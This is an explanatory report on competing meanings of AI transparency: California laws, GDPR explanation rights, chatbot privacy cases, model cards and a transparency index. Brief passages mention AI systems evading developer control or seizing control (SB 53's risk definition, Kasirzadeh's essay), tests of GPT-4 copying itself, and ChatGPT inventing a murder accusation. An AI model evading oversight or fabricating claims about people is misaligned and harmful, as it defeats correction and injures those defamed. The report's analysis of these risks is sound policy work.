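# What AI policy coalitions mean by "transparency", and what each version reveals

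## What transparency means in AI policy and who asks for it

In AI policy, transparency means disclosing information about an AI system or the company that makes it to people who would not otherwise have it. Almost everyone in the debate favours it, but they ask for different things, all of which policymakers call transparency. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software wants the reasons for that one decision. A researcher wants a public document on how a model performed in tests and where it fails. A photographer wants to know what is in the training data, the text and images from which a model learns. A state emergency office wants a report when a model causes serious harm, and an engineer who knows of a danger at their company wants to be able to report it without losing their job.

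Two California laws have "transparency" in their names. The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires large AI companies to label AI-generated content and give consumers a tool for detecting it (Senator Josh Becker's office, *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*). It is now in force and covers images, video and audio but not text (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*). The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), from 2025, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It concerns the risk that those models contribute to mass deaths or enormous damage, and does not deal with labels. Even legislative staff mix such laws up. In an analysis of a copyright bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) said the labelling act requires developers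 to post a summary of their training data, but that duty comes from a third law.

In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) listed seven definitions of transparency in use, including plain-language disclosure of how a company handles consumer data, information that lets another scientist reproduce a result, and explanations of how a system works. They found that policymakers made vague demands and engineers then solved a different problem. None of the seven definitions mentions accidents or dangerous abilities.

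International principles also start from the user. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* begins with the duty to tell people that AI is in use, and generally leaves out source code and proprietary datasets, which a copyright holder would want to inspect. In *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024) compared 11 sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions and sorted the requirements under two questions, whether an AI system is in use and how it works. All 11 called for some technical disclosure, but the scope and detail varied widely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, uses the term more broadly. Its chapter on transparency includes third-party risk assessment and whistleblower protection.

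### Five questions that separate the versions

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that even the most detailed regulatory frameworks don't fully specify what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions, and that disclosure without a particular purpose tends to become a token gesture. Answering five questions would fill most of the gap: what the developer discloses, to whom, when, in what detail, and who can check that it is true. The table gives typical answers, taken where possible from California's SB 53 and AB 412, the copyright bill. A committee held back AB 412 in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412* (2026).

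| Version | What | To whom | When | Detail | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one decision | The main factors behind it | The person affected | After the decision | Plain language, no source code | The person, by challenging the outcome |
| Public document (SB 53) | Intended uses and restrictions; from the largest developers, also risk assessments | Anyone | By the day of release | Summaries, with redactions allowed | Few people outside the company |
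| Data access (AB 412, not law) | Which of an owner's registered works went into training | The owner | Within 30 days of a request | A list of works | A court, if the owner sues |
| Report to government (SB 53) | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, sooner if lives are at risk | A short, plain statement | The office, which must review it |
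| Disclosure by staff (SB 53) | A danger or a breach of the law | The attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | When the employee has reasonable cause | Whatever the employee knows | The authority that receives it |

Who receives a disclosure affects what it can contain and who can use it. A developer can tell a government office things that it could not safely publish, such as a weakness that an attacker might exploit. For this reason, SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but this means that journalists, customers and outside researchers cannot read them. A disclosure can therefore be useful to an overseer (anyone with the task or power to check a developer, such as a regulator, legislator, court, auditor or government testing institute) even when nobody else can see it.

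The weak point of transparency is usually verification. A reader can follow a chatbot's citation to the source and see whether it supports the answer, but nobody outside a company can rerun a safety test on a model that the company has not let them use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this complaint about SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

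### The coalitions and what they want to do with the information

Privacy and digital-rights advocates want people to be able to find out what information a company holds about them and to contest its decisions. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already required part of this before chatbots were common. Many AI ethics researchers have a related goal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes transparency in their field as making automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, often with a focus on bias against particular groups.

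Copyright holders need the information to make a claim. The Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill's author argued that owners cannot exercise their rights until they know how developers have used their material. Owners who learn that a developer used their material may then seek a licence fee, settle or sue.

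Safety researchers want transparency that helps governments. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argued in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that to track and respond to the risks of frontier AI, governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

Some AI companies support disclosure rules that would apply to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported SB 53. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it argued that without a common duty, competition could push developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. Companies that build products on other firms' models also want transparency. The early adopters interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), who build systems out of several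 cooperating AI agents, wanted different kinds of transparency for themselves as developers, for their users and for governance. For them, governance included spotting data leaks, checking compliance with privacy rules and justifying decisions to outsiders.

These coalitions overlap. The Assembly Committee's list of SB 53's supporters includes Oakland Privacy, the Public Interest Privacy Center and the state's labour federation, as well as Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic. Late amendments had narrowed the bill days before, and the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions, so the list overstates how settled the agreement was. Industry was split, with the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposing the bill.

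Digital-rights groups and creators both distrust large AI companies, but they disagreed over AB 412. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties organisation, had earlier written that the bill "masquerades as a transparency bill", called it a government-mandated "reading list", and said it would mainly create a new kind of lawsuit. In a June 2026 letter, EFF (2026) said that it supported "thoughtful transparency" but that developers could not do what the bill asked. The Copyright Office has no system for mass automated searches, and a single website may hold millions of posts and photographs with no reliable sign of who owns them. A version of the bill from later that month had owners supply their own registration numbers, which would remove some of this searching but would not address EFF's other concern, that the cost of compliance favours the largest firms.

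Researchers are similarly divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. Researchers in both fields worry about a lack of transparency in training data. Ethics papers examine where data came from to hold someone accountable, and look at copyrighted, illegal or abusive material. Safety papers study how the data affect a model's abilities, what the model has memorised and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. The two fields rarely address each other's concerns. The analysis put 95.4% of the papers in a category it called disengagement. A language model assigned the scores behind that figure, and initial agreement in the human check was modest, but the imbalance is so large that moderate scoring errors would hardly change it. Roytburg and Miller found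 a similar divide in a network of authors from 6,442 conference papers, where 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

### One chatbot and four people with questions

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot. Its training data include old forum posts that mention people's names and illnesses, several thousand novels, and enough biology for the chatbot to discuss how viruses spread.

A user who has been asking a chatbot about her headaches wants to know whether the company keeps those conversations, who can read them and whether they will be used to train the next model. If the chatbot tells her not to see a doctor, she wants to know what that advice is based on. She needs short answers in ordinary language while she is using the chatbot.

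A novelist wants to know whether the company used her books, which ones, and from what copies. A training-data summary that lists "published fiction" is nearly useless to her. She needs membership access, which would let her name a work and get a yes or no. The answer can still be useful a year after the model's release, since she may use it in court.

A biosecurity official asks whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen more than a search engine could. The official also wants to know who ran the tests, whether they tried the model with its safeguards switched off, and what the company did about the results. This information is most useful before release, or even earlier if the company's own staff use the model for months beforehand. Much of it should stay confidential, because a detailed account of what the model got right could help an attacker.

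A pharmacy chain that plans to put the chatbot on its website has commercial reasons to ask how often it gets drug interactions wrong, which uses the terms forbid, where customers' data go, and whether the developer will give notice before changing the model. A model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limits, would answer some of these questions, and the contract would have to cover the rest.

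The company could answer any one of these people fully and honestly without giving the others the information they want. A complete list of the novels would not show what the model can do with a virus, and the biological test results would not show the user who reads her messages. Their concerns do overlap somewhat. The official might care whether the training data included virology papers, and a security failure that exposed the user's conversations would also worry the pharmacy. But a regulator who required "transparency" from this company without specifying what to disclose would probably get whichever document was easiest to produce.

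### Consumer risk and catastrophic risk

The user's and the official's questions concern harms of very different size. Consumer risk is the risk to individual users or other affected people, for example from misuse of personal data, unfair decisions or misleading output. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm. SB 53 gives it a legal threshold, which appears in the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

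- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. This exclusion follows the working group's advice to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and other older technologies already allow.

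The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across many separate cases. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to a hundred thousand people, one at a time over three years, might cause far more than 50 serious injuries and still fall outside the definition. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) raises a related objection about threats to humanity's survival. Some might come from one decisive event, such as an AI system seizing control, but others might build up as social harms compound and weaken institutions. On this view, social and existential risk can't be sharply separated, and research that looks only for the decisive event will miss the slower route. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against defining the field of AI safety by catastrophe alone.

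Others object that attention and money are limited, and that devoting them to improbable extreme events takes them away from people whom AI already harms, often people in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into a specification. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that came before SB 53, he too complained that it regulated systems by size and ignored whether they made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

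The objections are persuasive about how harm happens and where money should go, but less relevant to disclosure. Even if privacy violations and engineered pandemics are on the same continuum, a notice about data retention contains no evidence about whether a model can help with a weapon, so an overseer who needs that evidence has to ask for it separately.

### What users, builders and policymakers say they get

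*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of what different groups want. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the researchers surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers, including policy advisers. The three groups described transparency in similar terms, and all three chose accuracy and the protection of personal data above everything else when asked what mattered most when they used AI tools. But a smaller share of end-users (28%) than of builders (53%) or policymakers (49%) said current practice reflected their needs very well.

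Smith and colleagues also asked about 13 transparency features, such as citations, privacy information and independent audits. The groups rated them about equally important, at 82 to 84 on a 100-point scale. But on average, end-users who gave a definite answer said their AI tool offered a given feature 47% of the time, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. End-users may report fewer features partly because they do not know where to look. Only 29% of them had heard of or used system cards, the long reports on tests and safeguards that now accompany major models, compared with 73% of builders. Labels on AI-generated content, the subject of California's labelling law, were a priority for about a third of policymakers but only 13 to 15% of builders and end-users.

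These figures may not hold beyond the people who answered. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and 110 through their own professional networks. About two-thirds of the sample lived in the United States or South Africa. Most builders came from Prolific according to the main text, but from the networks according to an appendix. The totals fit the appendix better if nearly all end-users came from Prolific. Colleagues of transparency researchers may well know more about documentation than other builders do. Even a random sample of 56 policymakers would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between their 49% and the builders' 53% means little. The gap between end-users and builders is too large to attribute to chance, but the recruitment could explain some of it.

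The list of features also limits the findings. Six features concern what a user sees, including labels, explanations, confidence scores and citations. The other seven concern governance and include training-data information, audits, benchmarks and ways to appeal. None of them is a test for dangerous capabilities, an incident report to a government or a protected channel for staff. The nearest items are public documentation of "known risks" and independent audits, and 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether their tool had the audits. Even the special scenario for policymakers had them judge a chatbot's answer about transparency standards, not oversee a developer. Smith and colleagues found agreement about products people use, but they did not ask the policymakers whether they feel well informed about catastrophic risk.

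## Privacy advocates: notice, access and explanation

Privacy advocates were asking for transparency about computers decades before the current debate over AI. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of "fair information practices" for computerised records. Under this code, no organisation should keep a database whose existence is secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it, correct errors in it, and stop it being used for a new purpose without their consent. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies but not companies. The EU later made similar principles binding on companies, first through a directive in 1995 and since May 2018 through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018,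 and by 2025 about 20 US states had one.

### What the GDPR lets a person ask for

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Its transparency duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

People usually first encounter the GDPR's transparency rules through a privacy notice. Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from someone must tell them at that point who it is, what it will use the data for, on what legal basis, who else will receive the data and how long it will keep them. Article 14 requires much the same when the data come from somewhere else, such as a data broker or a public website. If the company makes fully automated decisions with serious effects, both articles also require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.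 Article 12 requires all of this to be in plain language.

Article 15 lets the person ask a company whether it is processing data about them. The company must answer and, if it is, supply a copy of the data, normally within a month. The person can also ask again for the logic of any automated decision. These requests have uses beyond privacy. Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles from the German news site netzpolitik.org.

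Article 22 of the GDPR goes beyond disclosure. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

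These conditions exclude most of what chatbots do. A user who asks a chatbot about her headaches and then decides not to see a doctor has made the decision herself, however bad the advice was. She can ask for a copy of her conversations, but she would struggle to use Article 15 to demand an explanation of its answer.

### How much explanation a company owes

The leading case on explanation is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain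 socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment the operator had relied on.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the company had already said enough. The customer then challenged the city's decision in a second court. An expert whom that court appointed listed what she would need:

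- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores produced by the same rule over a year, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice of the EU instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies that right, because most people could not follow them. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and the company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's plain-language summary, suggests describing how far different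 data would have changed the result. A company might tell an applicant that two more years at the same address would have been enough.

The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That authority or court then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that companies could normally refuse access requests that would reveal trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

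The customer gets an explanation she can understand, but not necessarily the means to recalculate her score. The Viennese court had worried that companies could supply a false explanation if nobody could check it. When a company claims secrecy, the authority or court can see the material and do some of that checking for her, if it has the time and expertise.

### Why language models are a harder case

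A language model learns from text about millions of people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. It has no separate file on any of them that the developer could look up, as a credit agency can for a customer.

Article 14 of the GDPR requires developers to notify people whose personal data they have copied from websites. It excuses individual notices where they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as long as the developer protects people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. But a general notice on a website doesn't tell a particular person whether the model learned from their forum posts. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies membership access, a yes or no about whether a given document was in the training data, as the minimum disclosure that would answer this question. The paper found no current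 policy that requires it. On personal information, California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose only whether their datasets include any.

People can question the model itself, but its answers prove little about what it was trained on. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it on request. Models can also produce, word for word, a passage that was not in their training data.

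Correction and deletion are harder still. A model's learned information is spread across billions of numerical settings, so there is no entry to erase. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove particular information after training, but Shen and colleagues point out that these do not guarantee any change in what the model produces. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a date of birth that ChatGPT got wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking a prompt may protect someone from embarrassment without changing the model.

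Sometimes the false statement was never in the data. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence, as Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, relying on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. ChatGPT has since stopped producing the false account, which noyb attributes to its new ability to search the web. This does not show whether the underlying model has changed.

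Lawyers also disagree about whether the GDPR covers such inventions. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Jansen and Meyerdierks argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case looks strong on that test, because ChatGPT gave his full name and mixed the invention with details resembling his real life. If a regulator decided that the invention was not his personal data, he would have no right under the GDPR to have it corrected.

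### Where the chatbot cases stand

Holmen's complaint was still pending in late 2026. It has moved from Norway to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is the lead regulator for OpenAI because the company's European base is in Dublin. The last update on noyb's case page dates from June 2025.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than any other regulator. In March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had given people too little information, had failed to report the 2023 breach and had no system for checking users' ages.

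A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Its reasons, published in May, concern only jurisdiction, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine, so the Garante should have handed over the case. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had given people enough information. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

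Regulators have changed companies' practices more through pressure than through fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. The Cross-Border Data Forum also describes how the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause, for nearly a year, its plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and how X agreed to stop training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts after the regulator took it to court.

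The most recent example concerns AI agents, which can read a user's email or messages to act for them. In December 2026 Ireland's regulator announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained this way, and that they had promised not to (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026)). It warned that people who write to someone with such an agent are unlikely to know it exists. A privacy notice to the agent's user would not reach those people. The regulator learned of the plans and changed them, but it did not name the companies, so the public cannot tell which companies made the promises.

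The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for reforming it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would keep the current definition of personal data and make AI training easier, and it now goes to talks with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" because companies could generally use personal data for AI without asking for consent (*AI*, 2026).

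That dispute is mainly about permission, and a company that does not need consent still has to inform people and answer access requests. Other parts of the reform affect those duties directly. Agence Europe reported that a draft from the first half of 2026 kept a new exception to the Article 13 duty to inform, though not for employers or public authorities. An earlier draft had dropped a plan to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

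### California's rules on decisions and deletion

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They apply when technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care. A business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules as adopted gave businesses already using such systems until 1 January 2027 to comply. Minnesota's privacy law comes close to the Court of Justice's suggestion by entitling people to the reason for a significant decision based on profiling and, where feasible, to know what they could have done to get a different one.

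In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's union federation sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that its definitions were too broad. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) also describes two new deletion laws. Until now, consumers could make a business delete only the information it had collected from them. SB 923 extends this right to information the business has collected about them from other sources. AB 883 requires data brokers, which trade in personal information, to check the state's shared system for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45.

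SB 923 addresses a gap that matters for AI because much of the personal data developers hold comes from third parties. California also amended its privacy law in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. But deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and a legal right to deletion does not provide a method for removing it.

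### Who reads the notices

The standard criticism of privacy notices is that hardly anyone reads them. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would need roughly 200 hours a year. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network that the participants believed was real. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

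Fuller notices would probably make this worse. Shen and colleagues argue that a complete account of where an AI developer got its data and how it processed them would overwhelm ordinary consumers. Even a careful reader may have no better alternative, because developers generally train on as much of the internet as they can.

Defenders of notices reply that consumers are not the only readers. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else, and designing policy so that private litigants can also use the disclosures. A published notice also commits the company to a statement that regulators can compare with its conduct. In September 2026, for example, Constantin reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays people to read users' chats, and noted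 that EU law makes the company that collects the data responsible for telling users. Once such a practice is public, anyone can check whether the company's notice mentioned it.

This is a good reason to keep notices, but it applies only when they are specific. If a company writes that it may use data "to improve our services", a journalist will struggle to show that the company has broken its word.

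### What reaches an overseer of catastrophic risk

Someone who used all of these rights against a frontier developer would get a privacy notice, a copy of their account details and conversations, and perhaps the reasons for a decision about them. An official would learn almost nothing from this about whether the model could plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen. Even many such requests would not help much, because each concerns one person's data.

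Privacy regulators can see much more than individuals can. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff have a duty of secrecy, which weakens a company's case for withholding confidential documents. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also runs a voluntary scheme, described in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), in which companies discuss products with it before launch. An overseer of catastrophic risk would also want to see products at that stage. But the commission's task is data protection, and its observations on AI cover subjects such as legal basis, children's data and automated decisions. To demand the results of a test of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons, it would have to show how those results relate to personal data.

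The two concerns overlap most in security. An agent with access to someone's email could leak private messages, and an attacker who took control of the agent could use the same access. The GDPR requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an AI system broke into a company and copied its customer records, the company would normally have to report the breach, whether or not the AI's developer said anything. The report would describe the stolen data and the likely effect on customers, but the company might not know that an AI system was responsible.

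## Developers' documentation: datasheets, model cards and transparency scores

Privacy law mostly gives information to one person at a time. In 2018 and 2019, researchers who studied bias in AI proposed that developers also publish standard documents about their data and models. Companies adopted the idea, and later versions of these documents are now a main public source on what a new model can do and how its developer tested it.

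### Datasheets and model cards

In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, and a business that bought one of the programs had no easy way to discover it.

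Gebru and six colleagues, including the AI scholar Kate Crawford, first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* that March. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet that lists its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet consists of questions for whoever created a dataset, in seven groups:

- motivation: why they made the dataset and who paid for it;
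- composition: what it contains, what is missing, and whether it identifies groups of people or includes confidential material;
- collection: how they obtained the data, what they paid the workers involved, and whether the people in the data knew and consented;
- preprocessing: how they cleaned and labelled the data;
- uses: what the dataset is suitable for, and what nobody should use it for;
- distribution: who can have it and on what terms;
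- maintenance: who will correct errors and publish updates.

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, presented *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in January 2019. Their model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. The first two sections give basic details, such as the developer and version, and the model's intended uses. Others cover the training data, test data, performance measures, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. The most distinctive are "factors", which lists the groups and conditions for which performance might differ, and "quantitative analyses", which gives separate results for them.

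One sample model card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Another card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. An early version gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian", and the card shows how far a later version corrected this.

These researchers wanted to expose unequal error rates, the use of systems for untested purposes, and the inclusion of people's data without their knowledge. Their format suits a program with one job, because a tester can list the groups it might fail and count the errors. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of jobs, and its most dangerous ability may be one that nobody intended. A model card's ethical considerations section has room to describe risks and their size, but the format doesn't require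 a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### System cards and the GPT-4 report

Companies rarely offer a model on its own. A chatbot also has filters, monitoring and rules of use, which affect what people can do with it. In early 2022, Meta used the name "system card" for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts. That April, OpenAI drew on both model cards and system cards for a document on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. In March 2023, it published a roughly 60-page system card for its language model GPT-4.

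The GPT-4 card still covers bias and false statements, but it gives much more space than a model card does to deliberate misuse and dangerous abilities. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model produce harmful output in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and found early versions ineffective at this. Other leading developers now publish similar documents. The section on safety researchers covers how good their dangerous-capability results are.

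OpenAI also became more secretive with the same release. When it described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts) and listed the training datasets with the share of each. In the GPT-4 technical report, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said only that the training data included public material and material licensed from others. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how much to publish.

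A reader of the GPT-4 documents could therefore learn more about how people might misuse the model than about how OpenAI had made it. This was partly an improvement for anyone overseeing catastrophic risk, because the results of weapons-related tests of the model are more useful to them than a parameter count. But the missing information also makes the tests harder to trust. If the training data included the test questions, or close copies of them, the model may have memorised the answers, and an outsider who knows nothing about the data can't tell.

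### What 32,000 model cards leave out

Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in about three-quarters of the cards, the limitations section in about 17%, evaluation in about 15% and environmental impact in 2%.

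One likely reason is effort. Common training software can write much of the training section automatically, but someone has to run tests to fill in the evaluation section and admit weaknesses to fill in the limitations. Developers therefore most often leave out the parts that Mitchell and Gebru's team cared about most. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads then rose somewhat, so better documentation may have a commercial benefit.

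Most models on Hugging Face are small or adapted from other people's models, so these figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. They do show how developers fill in a voluntary template when nobody checks it. Smith and colleagues point out that even a complete card describes a system at one moment, while the developer may go on changing it.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

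Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and colleagues at MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. The index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Its intended audiences, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, include academics who rely on commercial models, policymakers, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm.

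*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes/no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Companies can submit a report that addresses each indicator. If an important company declines, the index team prepares the report from public information. Two team members then score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies can dispute their scores, and these disputes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

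Every indicator has the same weight. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies in the 2025 edition did, and one point for publishing risk test results when it releases the model, which four did.

Companies also earn points for disclosure, whatever it reveals. Under the scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, a company earns the point on whistleblower protection by describing its policy in detail or by stating that it has none. The same applies to risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which a developer would delay or cancel a release) and to measures against model theft. This is consistent, because an admission that no policy exists is useful information, but it means that a high score does not show that a company is careful.

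### Three editions and a 17-point fall

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies; the team's search for 6 |

The December 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), showed no newer one in July 2026. That edition's scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

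The rise in 2024 came largely from the change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but companies now wrote their own reports and each included new information for an average of 16.6 indicators.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators and the companies both changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones, on subjects such as synthetic data, AI agents and whistleblower protection. It also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by stating that its model could do "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

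Four of the 13 companies were new to the index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5, while the five companies that had left since 2024 had averaged more than 60. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from roughly 55 to 49. Most of the 17-point drop therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored, and the stricter indicators probably account for some of the rest.

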